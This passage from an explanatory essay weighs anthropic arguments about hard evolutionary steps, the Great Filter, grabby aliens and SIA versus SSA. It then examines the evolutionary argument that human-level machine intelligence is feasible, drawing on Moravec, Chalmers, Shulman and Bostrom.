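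Watson combines the two approaches. He keeps a few improbable biological events but adds the time the planet took to respond to them. He estimates a delay of roughly half a billion years between the start of oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the rise of oxygen, and of more than a billion years between the first complex cells and the spread of large animals. These delays leave less time for hard steps. If they add up to 1.5 billion years, and Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left, the simple estimate of the number of hard steps falls from 4.4/1.1, or four, to 2.9/1.1, or about 2.6. Watson himself estimates two or three.

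### Findings that could decide between the models

Observations of other planets would be especially useful because we would exist whatever we found there. Mills and colleagues list what telescopes might find in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets and what each result would suggest.

| Finding | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Few signs of life | Life rarely begins |
| Many planets with life, few with oxygen-rich air | Oxygen-producing photosynthesis, or the build-up of oxygen, is hard |
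| Many with each, and more oxygen on older planets | None of these steps is hard |
| Signs of technology on many old planets | No step to a civilisation like ours is hard |

Watson predicts that astronomers may find air like that of the early Earth but probably not air like today's. In Mills and colleagues' model, both are common. Even a modest survey could favour one prediction over the other. If astronomers found no oxygen on 100 inhabited planets as old as Earth, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of such planets have it, but they couldn't tell whether the true share was 1 per cent or one in a billion.

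On Earth, the most valuable discovery would be a living or fossil organism with a separate origin, such as microbes unrelated to all other life or complex cells that evolved independently of ours. Finding older examples of our own ancestors would help less. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, even complex cells from 3 billion years ago would be compatible with an average wait of over a trillion years for such cells to evolve. Evidence of life within 5 million years of the first habitable conditions would show that abiogenesis isn't extremely rare. A later date might be enough if Earth stays habitable for longer than Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume. According to Zhu and colleagues, Graham and colleagues showed in 2024 that if Earth stays habitable for another 1.86 billion years, a precise enough date for the origin of life could statistically rule it out as a hard step, but with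 only 1 billion more years it could not.

Better measurements of ancient oxygen would test the environmental explanation directly. If there was enough oxygen for animals throughout the billion years before they evolved, a lack of oxygen can't have caused the delay. Laboratory work could also find an easy route to a transition that seems improbable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that the main puzzles about the origins of life and complex cells will remain unless researchers allow for exceptionally rare events. They accept that finding easy routes would prove them wrong.

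Oxygen-rich air on other planets would be evidence about how often photosynthesis evolves and oxygen builds up, but it wouldn't show whether complex cells or intelligence usually follow. If every step toward intelligent life is easy, astronomers should eventually find signs of technology on many Earth-like planets that are old enough.

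## The Great Filter and where it lies

Nobody has yet found any sign of a civilisation beyond Earth. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, treats this silence as evidence about the whole path from lifeless matter to a civilisation that spreads through space. He divides the path into nine stages:

1. a suitable star system
2. a molecule that copies itself, such as RNA
3. simple cells
4. complex cells
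5. sex
6. bodies made of many cells
7. large-brained animals that use tools
8. humanity's present stage
9. expansion through space

Hanson gives humanity a better than one in a thousand chance of reaching the last stage within a million years. He expects our descendants would then spread at close to the speed of light and use most of the matter and energy they reached. A civilisation that surrounded stars with solar collectors or took planets apart would make changes visible from far away. Astronomers have seen no such changes and can explain the stars and galaxies they observe without assuming that anyone has altered them. Hanson concludes that none of the billion trillion stars in the visible universe has produced an expansion that we could have noticed by now. At least one stage must therefore be very improbable, and he calls this barrier the Great Filter.

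Let f be the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to expand visibly. A given Earth-like planet then produces an expanding civilisation with probability pf. Among N such planets, the expected number of expanding civilisations is Npf, and the chance of none is about e^(−Npf). With 10^22 planets, that chance is 37 per cent if pf is 10^−22, but about 1 in 22,000 if pf is 10^−21. We see distant galaxies as they were long ago, so we have observed less of their history than this formula assumes, but Hanson reaches about the same limit on pf after allowing for the delay.

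The silence limits only the product of p and f. If the filter is early, p is tiny, for example because life almost never begins; if it is late, f is tiny, perhaps because civilisations nearly always destroy themselves. It's also possible that p and f are both fairly small.

Hanson thinks most of the Great Filter lies in our past. He counts roughly nine hard steps in the evolution of life, plus two other hurdles: starting with the right star and planet, and surviving our present stage. If the chance of passing each was one in a hundred on average, the chance of passing all eleven would be one in 10^22. However, the same count leads him to predict that Earth will stay habitable for only about another 300 million years, but recent estimates are several times longer. With four hard steps instead of nine, the average chance of passing each hurdle would have to be about 1 in 4,600 to give the same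 overall chance.

On this argument, the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the worse our prospects are. In a later blog post, *Beware future filters*, Hanson calculates that if even a tenth of the filter (measured in factors of ten) is still ahead of us, our chance of starting a visible expansion is below 1 per cent. For example, a tenth of a filter of 10^20 is a factor of 100.

### How the silence differs from our existence

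Every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their own planet, but observers don't have to find an empty sky. If other civilisations had expanded and left Earth alone, we could have evolved here and seen what they had built. The silence could therefore have turned out otherwise, and we can use its probability without first correcting for the fact that we exist. (This changes if expanding civilisations would have taken over Earth before we evolved.)

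Bostrom (2008) points out in *Where Are They?* that the selection effect still applies to the stages we have already passed. That we passed the first eight stages doesn't show they were easy, so an early filter remains possible.

A follower of SIA would disagree, because she takes our existence as strong evidence that p is high. She could then explain the silence only by a low f, so how we count observers affects what we should expect of our own future.

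### Why civilisations might not be visible

A late filter needn't involve extinction. *A Solution to the Fermi Paradox* lists three popular explanations for why civilisations don't spread far: interstellar travel is impossible, advanced civilisations have little interest in it, or they perish first. If travel is impossible, f is zero, but humanity could still survive for as long as its star system remains habitable.

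*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) proposes that no civilisation can keep growing exponentially, because it would use up its resources. In *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011), Kent suggests that species which advertise themselves tend to be wiped out, so that cosmic natural selection leaves the inconspicuous ones. He adds that intelligent species might also keep quiet as a precaution.

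Such explanations have to apply to nearly every civilisation. If a million civilisations in our galaxy had reached our stage and 99 per cent had stayed at home, the other 10,000 could still have spread. Bostrom points out that one would have been enough. A civilisation that stayed at home at first could also have begun to spread thousands of years later.

There has also been plenty of time to colonize the galaxy. Bostrom imagines a spacecraft that lands on a planet or asteroid, mines it for materials and builds copies of itself, which then travel to other stars. He estimates that such probes could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, and might need twenty million at a hundredth. Even an expansion a hundred times slower would take only two billion years, while the galaxy's disc is about ten billion years old. Limits on exponential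 growth therefore explain why we see no sign of other civilizations only if they also stop slow growth.

Hanson expects competition to favour expansion. Even if most members of a civilisation want to stay home, those who leave will eventually outnumber them unless someone controls everyone's reproduction and travel. He doubts that hidden predators could explain why we see no sign of other civilisations, because probes sent to destroy other life would benefit from settling the systems they visited and building more probes. But he extrapolates from life on Earth, and we can't check whether competition continues in civilisations much older than ours.

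Disasters that only delay expansion can't explain the silence either. Bostrom notes that a civilisation could collapse a thousand times and still have reached us hundreds of millions of years ago. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes are also poor candidates, since some civilisations would escape them by luck. He thinks the most likely late filter is a technology that almost every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always leads to disaster. His list of existential risks includes artificial intelligence with destructive goals, but this would explain the silence only if the AI didn't expand through space itself. SIA also counts against an expanding AI as the filter, because such an AI would leave less room for observers at our stage.

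### Why life on Mars would be bad news

Bostrom uses the Great Filter to argue that we should hope to find no life on Mars:

1. The silent sky shows that at least one step between a lifeless planet and visible expansion is very improbable.
2. If life began independently on both Mars and Earth, it began twice in one planetary system, so abiogenesis is probably not the improbable step.
3. The improbable step must then come later, either between simple life and our present stage or in our future.
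4. The discovery would therefore make a late filter more probable.

The discovery would change what we should expect to happen to us, but not what will happen. More complex fossils would be worse news because they would rule out a filter at more of the early steps. The table is for someone who assumes that the whole filter lies in one place and starts with the percentages in the first row. Each discovery is of something that evolved independently of life on Earth, and she takes it to rule out a filter at that stage or any earlier one.

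| Discovery on Mars | Filter at origin of life | At complex cells | At animals | At human-level intelligence | Ahead of us |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Microbes | 0% | 33% | 17% | 17% | 33% |
| Complex cells | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Animals | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 67% |

The discovery of microbes is bad news only to the extent that she had relied on abiogenesis to explain the silence. If she had given that explanation a probability of 4 per cent instead of 40, and increased the other figures in proportion, the discovery would have raised the chance of a late filter only from 32 per cent to 33.

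The second premise depends on the two origins being independent. Hanson points out that if life had spread from one planet to the other, we would know little more than before. Researchers would probably have to study the organisms' chemistry to rule out a common ancestor, which would be difficult if only fossils remained. Hanson also notes that Earth and Mars might have shared some special condition that made abiogenesis easy there but not elsewhere.

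No one has established that Mars ever had life. When Hanson wrote, scientists were debating a 1996 report of possible fossil microbes in a Martian meteorite, but most later concluded that the features could have formed without life. In 2025, scientists working with NASA's Perseverance rover reported minerals and organic carbon in an ancient Martian mudstone. They said that either microbes or chemical reactions without life might explain them.

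Confirming that Mars was always lifeless would be only mildly good news. If easy abiogenesis would have given Mars a 50% chance of developing life, a lifeless Mars favours difficult abiogenesis by only 2 to 1. Bostrom doesn't conclude that we should stop looking for life, since knowing about a danger ahead might help us deal with it.

### Whether the silence is surprising

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that many civilisations exist and the fact that we see no sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is said to have asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the conflict comes from using a single best guess for each step towards a civilisation, such as the chance that life begins, when our knowledge allows a wide range of values.

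"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a simple model in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation. If every factor is 0.1, the product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations. The chance of finding none would be e^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44. But if each factor is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.2, the average number of civilisations is still 100, while the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21 per cent. The galaxy may be empty because a few of the factors are very small, while other cases with far more than 100 civilisations keep the average up.

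In Sandberg and colleagues' main model, the average number of civilisations in the Milky Way is about 27 million, yet there is a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. When they take into account that we have seen no sign of other civilisations, the chance that we are alone rises to between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe, depending on how likely we would have been to notice others. They also find that this lack of evidence makes it more likely that the filter lies in our past.

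We can use their figures to estimate how much the silence should worry us. A late filter strong enough to stop every civilisation would make the silence certain. If earlier steps have a 38 per cent chance of leaving us alone in the observable universe, the silence would have a probability of at least 38 per cent even without such a filter. The likelihood ratio in favour of a late filter is therefore at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Someone who had given such a filter a probability of 10 per cent should raise it to no more than about 23 per cent.

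"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" makes the silence of the sky less worrying mainly because it allows the probability of abiogenesis to range over more than 200 orders of magnitude. A probability can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily close to 0, so widening the range mostly adds very small values. That is reasonable if we don't know how many chemical accidents life required, but less so if we don't know whether life could also have begun in other ways, because each additional route would make abiogenesis more probable. If chemists found that life begins on at least 1 per cent of suitable planets, much of the chance that we are alone would disappear, and the silence would be more worrying.

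The calculation also assumes that our existence isn't evidence against abiogenesis being very improbable. SIA would remove most of the weight on very low probabilities of abiogenesis.

### Why SIA points to a late filter

Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, applied SIA to the Great Filter and concluded that most of it probably lies ahead of us. Consider two scenarios for a galaxy with a billion Earth-like planets:

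| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching our stage (p) | 10^−9 | 10^−3 |
| Chance of then expanding (f) | 1 | 10^−6 |
| Expected civilisations that reach our stage | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected civilisations that expand | 1 | 1 |

The sky is equally likely to be silent in both scenarios, so the silence doesn't favour either. But a million times as many civilisations reach our stage if the filter is late, so SIA favours the late filter by a factor of 10^6. Prior odds of 1,000 to 1 for an early filter therefore become odds of 1,000 to 1 for a late one.

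In Grace's own illustration, which uses smaller numbers, a filter lets through one planet in three. It is initially equally likely to come before the first of three stages, between the first and second, or between the second and third. We are in the second stage, which contains one planet if the filter comes before it and three if the filter comes after it. Weighting each position by the number of planets at our stage raises the probability that the filter is ahead of us from a third to three fifths.

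More generally, SIA multiplies the prior weight of each combination of p and f by the expected number of civilisations at our stage that see an empty sky:

Np × e^(−Npf).

For a fixed f, this is largest when Npf = 1, so p = 1/(Nf). In a comment on *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Shulman broadly agrees that SIA pushes the frequency of civilisations up to roughly the highest value that doesn't make the silence too improbable. That value is about 1/N if f is close to 1, but can be a million times higher if f is one in a million.

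Although SIA otherwise strongly supports a high p, p can therefore be high only if something makes civilisations rarely become visible. If we knew that most civilisations expand and can be seen across the observable universe, even a follower of SIA would have to conclude that p is close to 10^−22. We don't know this, so under SIA a strong late filter can be likely even if its initial probability is very small. In Grace's example, we initially think there is a one in a billion chance that half the filter lies ahead, and otherwise expect the future part to be at most a factor of ten. If the total filter is 10^22, p is 10^−11 in the first case and at most 10^−21 in the second. SIA favours the first case by a factor of at least 10^10, which outweighs the initial odds and makes it at least ten times as probable as the second.

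Grace extended the argument to other rules in a thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010). She found that SIA and FNC both reliably imply that we have underestimated the risk of extinction, whereas the result under SSA depends on details such as the reference class. SSA also favours a late filter if the class includes the enormous populations that expanding civilisations would have, for the same reason as in the Doomsday argument, but this effect disappears if the class includes only civilisations at our stage.

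*SIA won't doom you* objects that arguments about the filter depend on time, and that we know roughly how old the galaxy is. SIA favours many civilisations at our stage now, which is compatible with easy expansion if they all arose too recently to spread. But probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could fill the galaxy in a few million years. If civilisations could have arisen at any time in the past five billion years, the chance that a given one arose in the last five million is one in a thousand, and the chance that a hundred independent ones all did is 10^−300. The objection therefore requires a common cause that delayed them all until recently, such as stellar explosions that sterilised planets throughout the galaxy.

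### Simulated observers

Grace's argument counts only civilisations that evolved. Drawing on interviews with Shulman, Xu argues in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* that SIA also has to count any simulated observers whose experiences are like ours. A civilisation that controlled many galaxies could simulate its ancestors or other young civilisations, and the simulated people might vastly outnumber those who evolved.

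In each of the two scenarios above, one civilisation expands. Suppose it simulates 10^18 civilisations at our stage. The late-filter scenario then contains 10^18 + 10^6 civilisations that could be ours, and the early-filter scenario contains 10^18 + 1, so the ratio between the two falls from a million to practically 1. SIA favours expansion by 10^12 to 1 over a scenario in which a million civilisations evolve and none ever expands.

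Xu concludes that SIA gives us overwhelming reason to think we are in a simulation, but little reason to expect a late filter in the unsimulated world. The number of simulations depends mainly on whether expanding civilisations eventually control most of the available resources. One such civilisation per reachable region would be enough to do this, whatever combination of p and f produced it. In a comment on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, the report's author says that SIA doesn't imply doom in that model either, once the model includes simulations.

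Under SIA, even a one in a million chance that the simulations exist and contain conscious observers would outweigh Grace's scenario, because there would be a trillion times as many observers. Doubting that simulated people would be conscious, or that anyone would bother to create them, is therefore not enough to avoid Xu's conclusion. Grace would have to be almost certain that such simulations are impossible, or reject the extra weight that large populations get under SIA, in which case she would also lose the argument for a late filter. Xu and Shulman examine what follows from SIA without endorsing it.

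### Civilisations that fill space

We could see other civilisations' work only if they had not taken over Earth, because otherwise we would not have arisen. If they usually take over every planet they reach, everyone at our stage lives in a region that no one has reached yet. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) build a model around this selection effect in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a fixed speed, visibly changes the space it controls, stops only when it meets another and prevents civilisations like ours from arising inside its territory.

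Hanson and colleagues designed the grabby civilisations model to explain why humanity appeared so early. If intelligence requires several hard steps, most civilisations should appear much later, around long-lived stars. The researchers calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life would arise after today, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. But if grabby civilisations fill the universe long before then, they set a deadline for other civilisations to evolve, and any civilisation that finds an empty sky must have evolved before that deadline.

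One of the model's three inputs is the power n, which determines how quickly the rate at which civilisations appear rises over time. Biologists use a similar power law for cancer, where a cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations before it forms a tumour. Hanson and colleagues estimate n, the number of hard steps, from two intervals in Earth's history. They get an estimate of 3.9 from the 1.1 billion years they allow for Earth's habitable future, and 12.5 from the roughly 0.4 billion years before life appeared. They use a middle value of 6 and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

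Another input is how often grabby civilisations begin. Hanson and colleagues estimate this by assuming that such civilisations typically begin around our date. At a much higher rate, they would have filled space before now, and at a much lower rate, most would begin later. Our date is informative even if humanity never expands, just as an astronaut who feels able to jump 1.3 metres on a strange planet can estimate its gravity without jumping.

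They infer the expansion speed from the fact that we don't see any grabby civilisations. Suppose that one began a billion light-years away and expands at half the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of space, we could see it for a billion years before it arrived. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, we could see it for only about ten million years. If grabby civilisations are common, seeing none suggests that they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light.

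From these inputs, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, although their light hasn't reached us. Each will eventually control between 10^5 and 3 × 10^7 galaxies, and we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. If each galaxy has a billion Earth-like planets, pf would be between about 10^−14 and 3 × 10^−17. Hanson's original argument gave a limit of 10^−22 by assuming that we would have seen any expansion in the visible universe, but in this model most of the places from which one would be visible have already been taken over.

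The model doesn't determine how much of the filter is early. "Quiet" civilisations, which never spread visibly, might be far more common than grabby ones. If grabby civilisations start as quiet ones, and quiet ones last a million years on average, the chance that a quiet civilisation becomes grabby must be below about one in a thousand for us to expect that even one other quiet civilisation was ever active where we could have seen it. The chance must be below one in 10,000 for us to expect another in our galaxy's history, and below one in ten million for us to expect one there now. Finding a quiet civilisation nearby would therefore suggest that very few civilisations at our stage ever expand.

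The estimates depend most on how surprising our early date is. The longer recent estimates of Earth's habitable future would lower the first figure for the number of hard steps from 3.9 to between two and three. The second figure, 12.5, would also be misleading if abiogenesis was easy, because an easy step happens quickly however many hard steps there are. With fewer than three hard steps and a moderate limit on how long planets stay habitable, we aren't especially early, and no deadline is needed to explain our date. Red dwarfs might also be unsuitable for life, which would make our date less surprising. Hanson and colleagues object that this explanation assumes intelligence must evolve much as it did on Earth. They suggest that it might instead evolve on ocean worlds, which would avoid many of the dangers around red dwarfs.

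Our early date is also surprising only if we should expect to be typical of all civilisations, including future ones. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we don't compare ourselves with later civilisations, because they don't share our evidence. Someone who accepts SIA can still believe that grabby civilisations exist, but not because we seem early.

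SIA also gives a different answer about how fast civilisations can expand. The physicist S. Jay Olson and the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Xu quotes, imagine someone who thinks the maximum speed is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 90 per cent of the speed of light. The volume a civilisation can fill in a given time grows with the cube of its speed, and 9³ is 729. Slower expansion therefore leaves room for roughly a thousand times as many civilisations at our stage, and SIA makes her 99.9 per cent confident in the lower speed. Slow expansion could explain why the sky is silent even if there are many civilisations, without requiring any of them to die out. But she would have settled a question about spacecraft engineering without studying spacecraft, much as the Presumptuous Philosopher settles a question in cosmology.

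Astronomers may be able to test part of the model. If grabby civilisations expand more slowly than Hanson and colleagues estimate and change the appearance of their territory only slightly, we may have overlooked them. Their borders would appear as long circular arcs across the sky.

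## The evolutionary argument for machine intelligence

One argument for the feasibility of artificial intelligence (AI) is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, can probably produce it too. But if evolution succeeded only through enormous luck, its success may be weak evidence of how hard the task is.

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that when we find something that evolved naturally, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". He compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy bodies could fly long before people built aeroplanes, which then surpassed the animals within a few decades. He also pointed out that large brains evolved separately in vertebrates and in molluscs such as the octopus, and inferred that intelligence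 is easier to construct than people sometimes assume.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the argument two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So there will be AI before long, unless something stops us from using our abilities.

By AI he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long" he means within centuries. A nuclear war or a decision to stop the research could prevent it. Moravec suggested that machines might match humans much sooner, within about a decade. They did not match humans in that time, and the comparison with evolution had not implied that they would.

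Chalmers recognises that evolution might have needed enormous luck to produce intelligence. He therefore suggests adding to both premises that evolution did so "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who thinks it took extraordinary luck must then reject the first premise, which Chalmers still finds plausible. But we can't dismiss an explanation that relies on extraordinary luck here, as we usually can, because if intelligence did require such luck, every observer would live on a planet that had it.

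The same problem affects the comparison with flight. Observers can exist without flying animals, just as they can without echolocation, so finding several kinds of flying animals on Earth is good evidence that flight isn't extremely hard to evolve. This reasoning fails for intelligence, which observers can't exist without. Shulman warns that an engineer who overlooked this might conclude from Earth's history that sonar and intelligence are about equally hard to build.

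Whatever the value of p, Moravec's argument establishes that intelligence is physically possible and can fit inside a skull, since the human brain is an example. The dispute is about how hard it is to find a design that works.

### The argument from problem difficulty

Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of the argument. In one, engineers rerun evolution on fast computers, so the conclusion depends on how much computing power they will have. The other, which they call the argument from problem difficulty, doesn't specify a method:

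1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, then building a machine with human-level intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If building one is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably manage it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before too long.

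They regard premise 1 as well established and are willing to grant premise 4. The selection effect threatens premise 2, while premise 3 is about engineering and needs separate support.

"How Hard is Artificial Intelligence? Evolutionary Arguments and Selection Effects" uses two scenarios to explain what "hard" means. In Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to human brains. Most planets with life produce human-level intelligence in this scenario. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and there is no smooth path, so only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence.

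Many possibilities lie between these two scenarios. If one living planet in a million produced intelligence, neither scenario would hold, so evidence against Hard Intelligence isn't necessarily evidence that intelligence evolves on most living planets. Each scenario also combines a claim about algorithms with a claim about planets, and one claim could be true without the other. If good algorithms were plentiful but nerve cells almost never evolved, intelligence would be extremely rare, yet writing an intelligent program might be fairly easy.

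### What SIA and SSA imply for the argument

SIA supports premise 2 almost regardless of the biological evidence, because it favours Non-hard over Hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10^1000. Shulman calls this argument almost a priori, meaning that it hardly depends on observation.

However, SIA doesn't imply that most planets with life produce intelligence. Simulated observers also count under SIA, and a few civilisations that controlled most of the universe's resources could simulate about as many observers as many civilisations could. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than one case per planetary system.

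SIA also affects how likely we should think AI is, apart from its effect on premise 2. Shulman and Bostrom cite Grace's argument that powerful AI would help civilisations overcome the barriers to interstellar travel. SIA favours explanations of the silent sky in which many civilisations reach our stage but don't spread, so it counts against such AI. But the possibility of simulations counts in favour of advanced AI under SIA, because such AI would make it easier to create enormous simulated populations. Someone who accepts SIA could therefore expect AI to be feasible without considering how intelligence evolved, but she would have to accept SIA's other surprising conclusions too.

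Under SSA with a reference class of civilisations, our existence is no evidence for premise 2, and we have to use the details of Earth's history. These don't exclude extreme difficulty. But octopuses and crows are evidence against an extremely hard step between the first simple nervous systems and complex learning, and our arrival date is evidence against hundreds of hard steps. Shulman lists three main possibilities that remain:

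- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from worm-like ancestors.
- A hard step separates humans from apes, crows and octopuses.
- The worm-like ancestor of all these animals happened to have a type of nervous system that evolution could easily extend.

### Hard steps in recent evolution

The timing evidence is most informative about the last few million years. Suppose there were five hard steps, the lower of the two numbers that Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, proposed, and that the last was the evolution of human intelligence, 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. The other four dates are then like random points in those 4.5 billion years. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about 6 million years ago, so the chance that at least one of the four falls after that is

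1 − (1 − 6/4,500)^4 ≈ 0.5%.

If the separation was 8 million years ago, the figure is still only 0.7 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude with high confidence that there has been at most one hard step since the separation.

This still allows one hard step. The calculation can't be evidence against human intelligence being a hard step, because it assumes this from the start. That step could be Carter's candidate, the final breakthrough in brain development, since according to Nautilus he meant human-level abilities such as language. As with any hard step, we can't tell from the dates how improbable it was.

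The limit is also much weaker over longer periods. The table again assumes five hard steps, with human intelligence as the last.

| Starting point | Million years ago | Chance of another hard step since then |
|---|---|---|
| Last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees | 6 | 0.5% |
| First primates | Up to 85 | Up to 7% |
| Last common ancestor of humans and crows | 300 | 24% |
| Last common ancestor of humans and octopuses | 560 | 41% |

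These figures fit Shulman's claim that more than one hard step since the first primates is unlikely. But the dates alone don't rule out a second hard step in the evolution of brains. For the earlier part of that history, we have to rely on octopuses and crows, which are evidence only about the abilities they share with us.

### Which steps engineers have to repeat

A step that is very hard for evolution can be irrelevant to engineers. The origin of life may have required enormous luck, but programmers don't need a molecule that copies itself. Their computers run on electricity, so they don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells, and they don't need multicellular bodies. Even if one of these steps made p as low as 10^−30, intelligent software would be no harder to write. Shulman and Bostrom add that unusual geology or luck in avoiding meteor impacts would probably not matter to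 AI designers.

Most of evolution's time may have gone into such steps. Moravec wrote that evolution took only two billion years to get from lifeless matter to a technological civilisation. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which discusses a related paper and is filed under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, replies that evolution apparently spent most of that time on much simpler organisms, perhaps even on single cells without a nucleus.

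A hard step in the design of brains would be a more serious obstacle. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer models of single nerve cells predict their behaviour very well, but may still get a subtle but important detail wrong. If the later evolution of intelligence also depended on some improbable feature of the worm-like ancestor we share with octopuses, engineers would have to find an equivalent.

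Some relevant steps might even have come before the first nerve cells. Shulman and Bostrom cite the computer scientist Eric Baum, who argues that the way genes are organised helps evolution search for useful designs. If he is right, engineers who use artificial evolution might also have to reproduce part of that organisation.

Shulman points out that engineers can at least study and dissect animals' nervous systems. He also concludes that if the hard steps came before animals like mice or chimpanzees evolved, human-level AI might follow AI at those animals' level with little warning.

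### Whether the objection is "moderately" defused

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection from selection effects is "wholly or moderately defused", depending on how we reason about observers. They were more confident in an earlier abstract, where they wrote that a probabilistic version of the evolutionary argument "emerges largely intact". The earlier abstract appears in *[LINK] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, an online discussion of the paper.

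"Wholly" is fair for someone who accepts SIA, at least if the objection is that intelligence might be as rare as one in 10^1000. "Moderately" applies to SSA and is harder to assess. One participant in the discussion asked why the hard-steps model should make easy evolution more probable. A reply, apparently from one of the paper's authors, explained that people might have expected hundreds of hard innovations, for example in brain design. If the dates rule out those possibilities, the remaining ones, including easy evolution, become more probable.

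The participant then objected that the model also excludes long sequences of easy steps. The second reply was that if intelligence evolves in fewer than 1 per cent of systems like ours, the model limits the number of hard steps, especially after brains or primates appeared, so engineers should find them easier to work around than we would otherwise expect. This is a reasonable argument for the feasibility of AI, but it doesn't defend premise 2. On this argument, evolution may still have been lucky, but much of the luck was probably irrelevant to engineers.

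How strongly the evidence supports easy evolution depends on where someone expected the difficulty to be. Suppose Ann and Ben are each initially 50 per cent confident that the design of brains involved no hard step. Ann spreads most of her remaining confidence over possibilities that the evidence rules out, but Ben doesn't. The table shows the case where the evidence rules out those possibilities completely and fits the others equally well.

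| Possibility | Ann, before | Ann, after | Ben, before | Ben, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hard step in brain design | 50% | 71% | 50% | 56% |
| A hard step between the worm-like ancestor and octopuses or crows | 20% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Hundreds of hard steps | 10% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| An improbable feature of the worm-like ancestor | 10% | 14% | 20% | 22% |
| One hard step between apes and humans | 10% | 14% | 20% | 22% |

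Even these modest increases may be too large, because the dates also count against very fast evolution, as Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge. Suppose half of the confidence in the first row rested on the idea that brains usually reach human level within 50 million years. They took more than 500 million years, which practically rules this out unless something, such as a lack of oxygen, held them back. Ann then ends up at 56 per cent and Ben at 38 per cent, so the evidence leaves Ben less confident than he started.

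The last two rows can include steps of any difficulty. If a single improbable step explains why intelligence is rare, the evidence hardly distinguishes a chance of one in a million from one in 10^1000. Shulman himself says that under SSA the likelihood ratios are not extreme and the answer depends on initial beliefs. "Moderately defused" is therefore a fair description for people like Ann, who expected many obstacles of kinds that Earth's history excludes, but it is too generous for people like Ben.

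### From easy evolution to feasible engineering

Premise 3 could be false even if intelligence was easy for evolution. Shulman and Bostrom warn that we can't use the evolutionary argument to support optimism about engineers. They add that someone optimistic enough to expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution wouldn't need the argument.

We can see when it matters by writing the chance that engineers succeed as

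P(success) = P(success if easy for evolution) × P(easy) + P(success if hard for evolution) × P(hard).

Suppose Ann thinks that engineers have an 80 per cent chance of creating machine intelligence if brain design was easy for evolution, and a 40 per cent chance if it was hard. When her confidence that it was easy rises from 50 to 71 per cent, her estimate of the engineers' chance rises only from 60 to 68 per cent. If she gave them the same chance in both cases, the evidence from evolution would not change her estimate.

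Shulman defends the link between evolution and engineering by treating evolution's success as an upper bound on the difficulty of producing intelligence. Evolution makes small random changes to existing designs, in large populations over many generations. Engineers have less time and fewer resources, but they can use theory and plan ahead. If intelligent search is much faster than evolution's, intelligence should be easier for engineers to produce than it was for evolution.

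Moravec describes how designing a system in stages can speed up the search for a good design. For example, 20 parts with two options each can be combined in about a million ways. If engineers can divide the parts into four groups of five and test each group separately, they need to try only 4 × 32, or 128, combinations. Evolution also builds in stages, such as cells, organs and whole animals. But engineers can exchange ideas and combine successes from different lines of work, so Moravec thinks technology advances far faster than evolution.

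This method works only if engineers can tell whether each group is any good before they have the rest. The smooth path in Non-hard Intelligence would help, because each small improvement would make a noticeable difference. That is a good reason to expect engineers to manage a problem that was easy for evolution, but it supports premise 3 only if such a path is the reason intelligence evolved easily. Intelligence might instead have evolved reliably because evolution had a whole planet of organisms and hundreds of millions of years, which no laboratory has.

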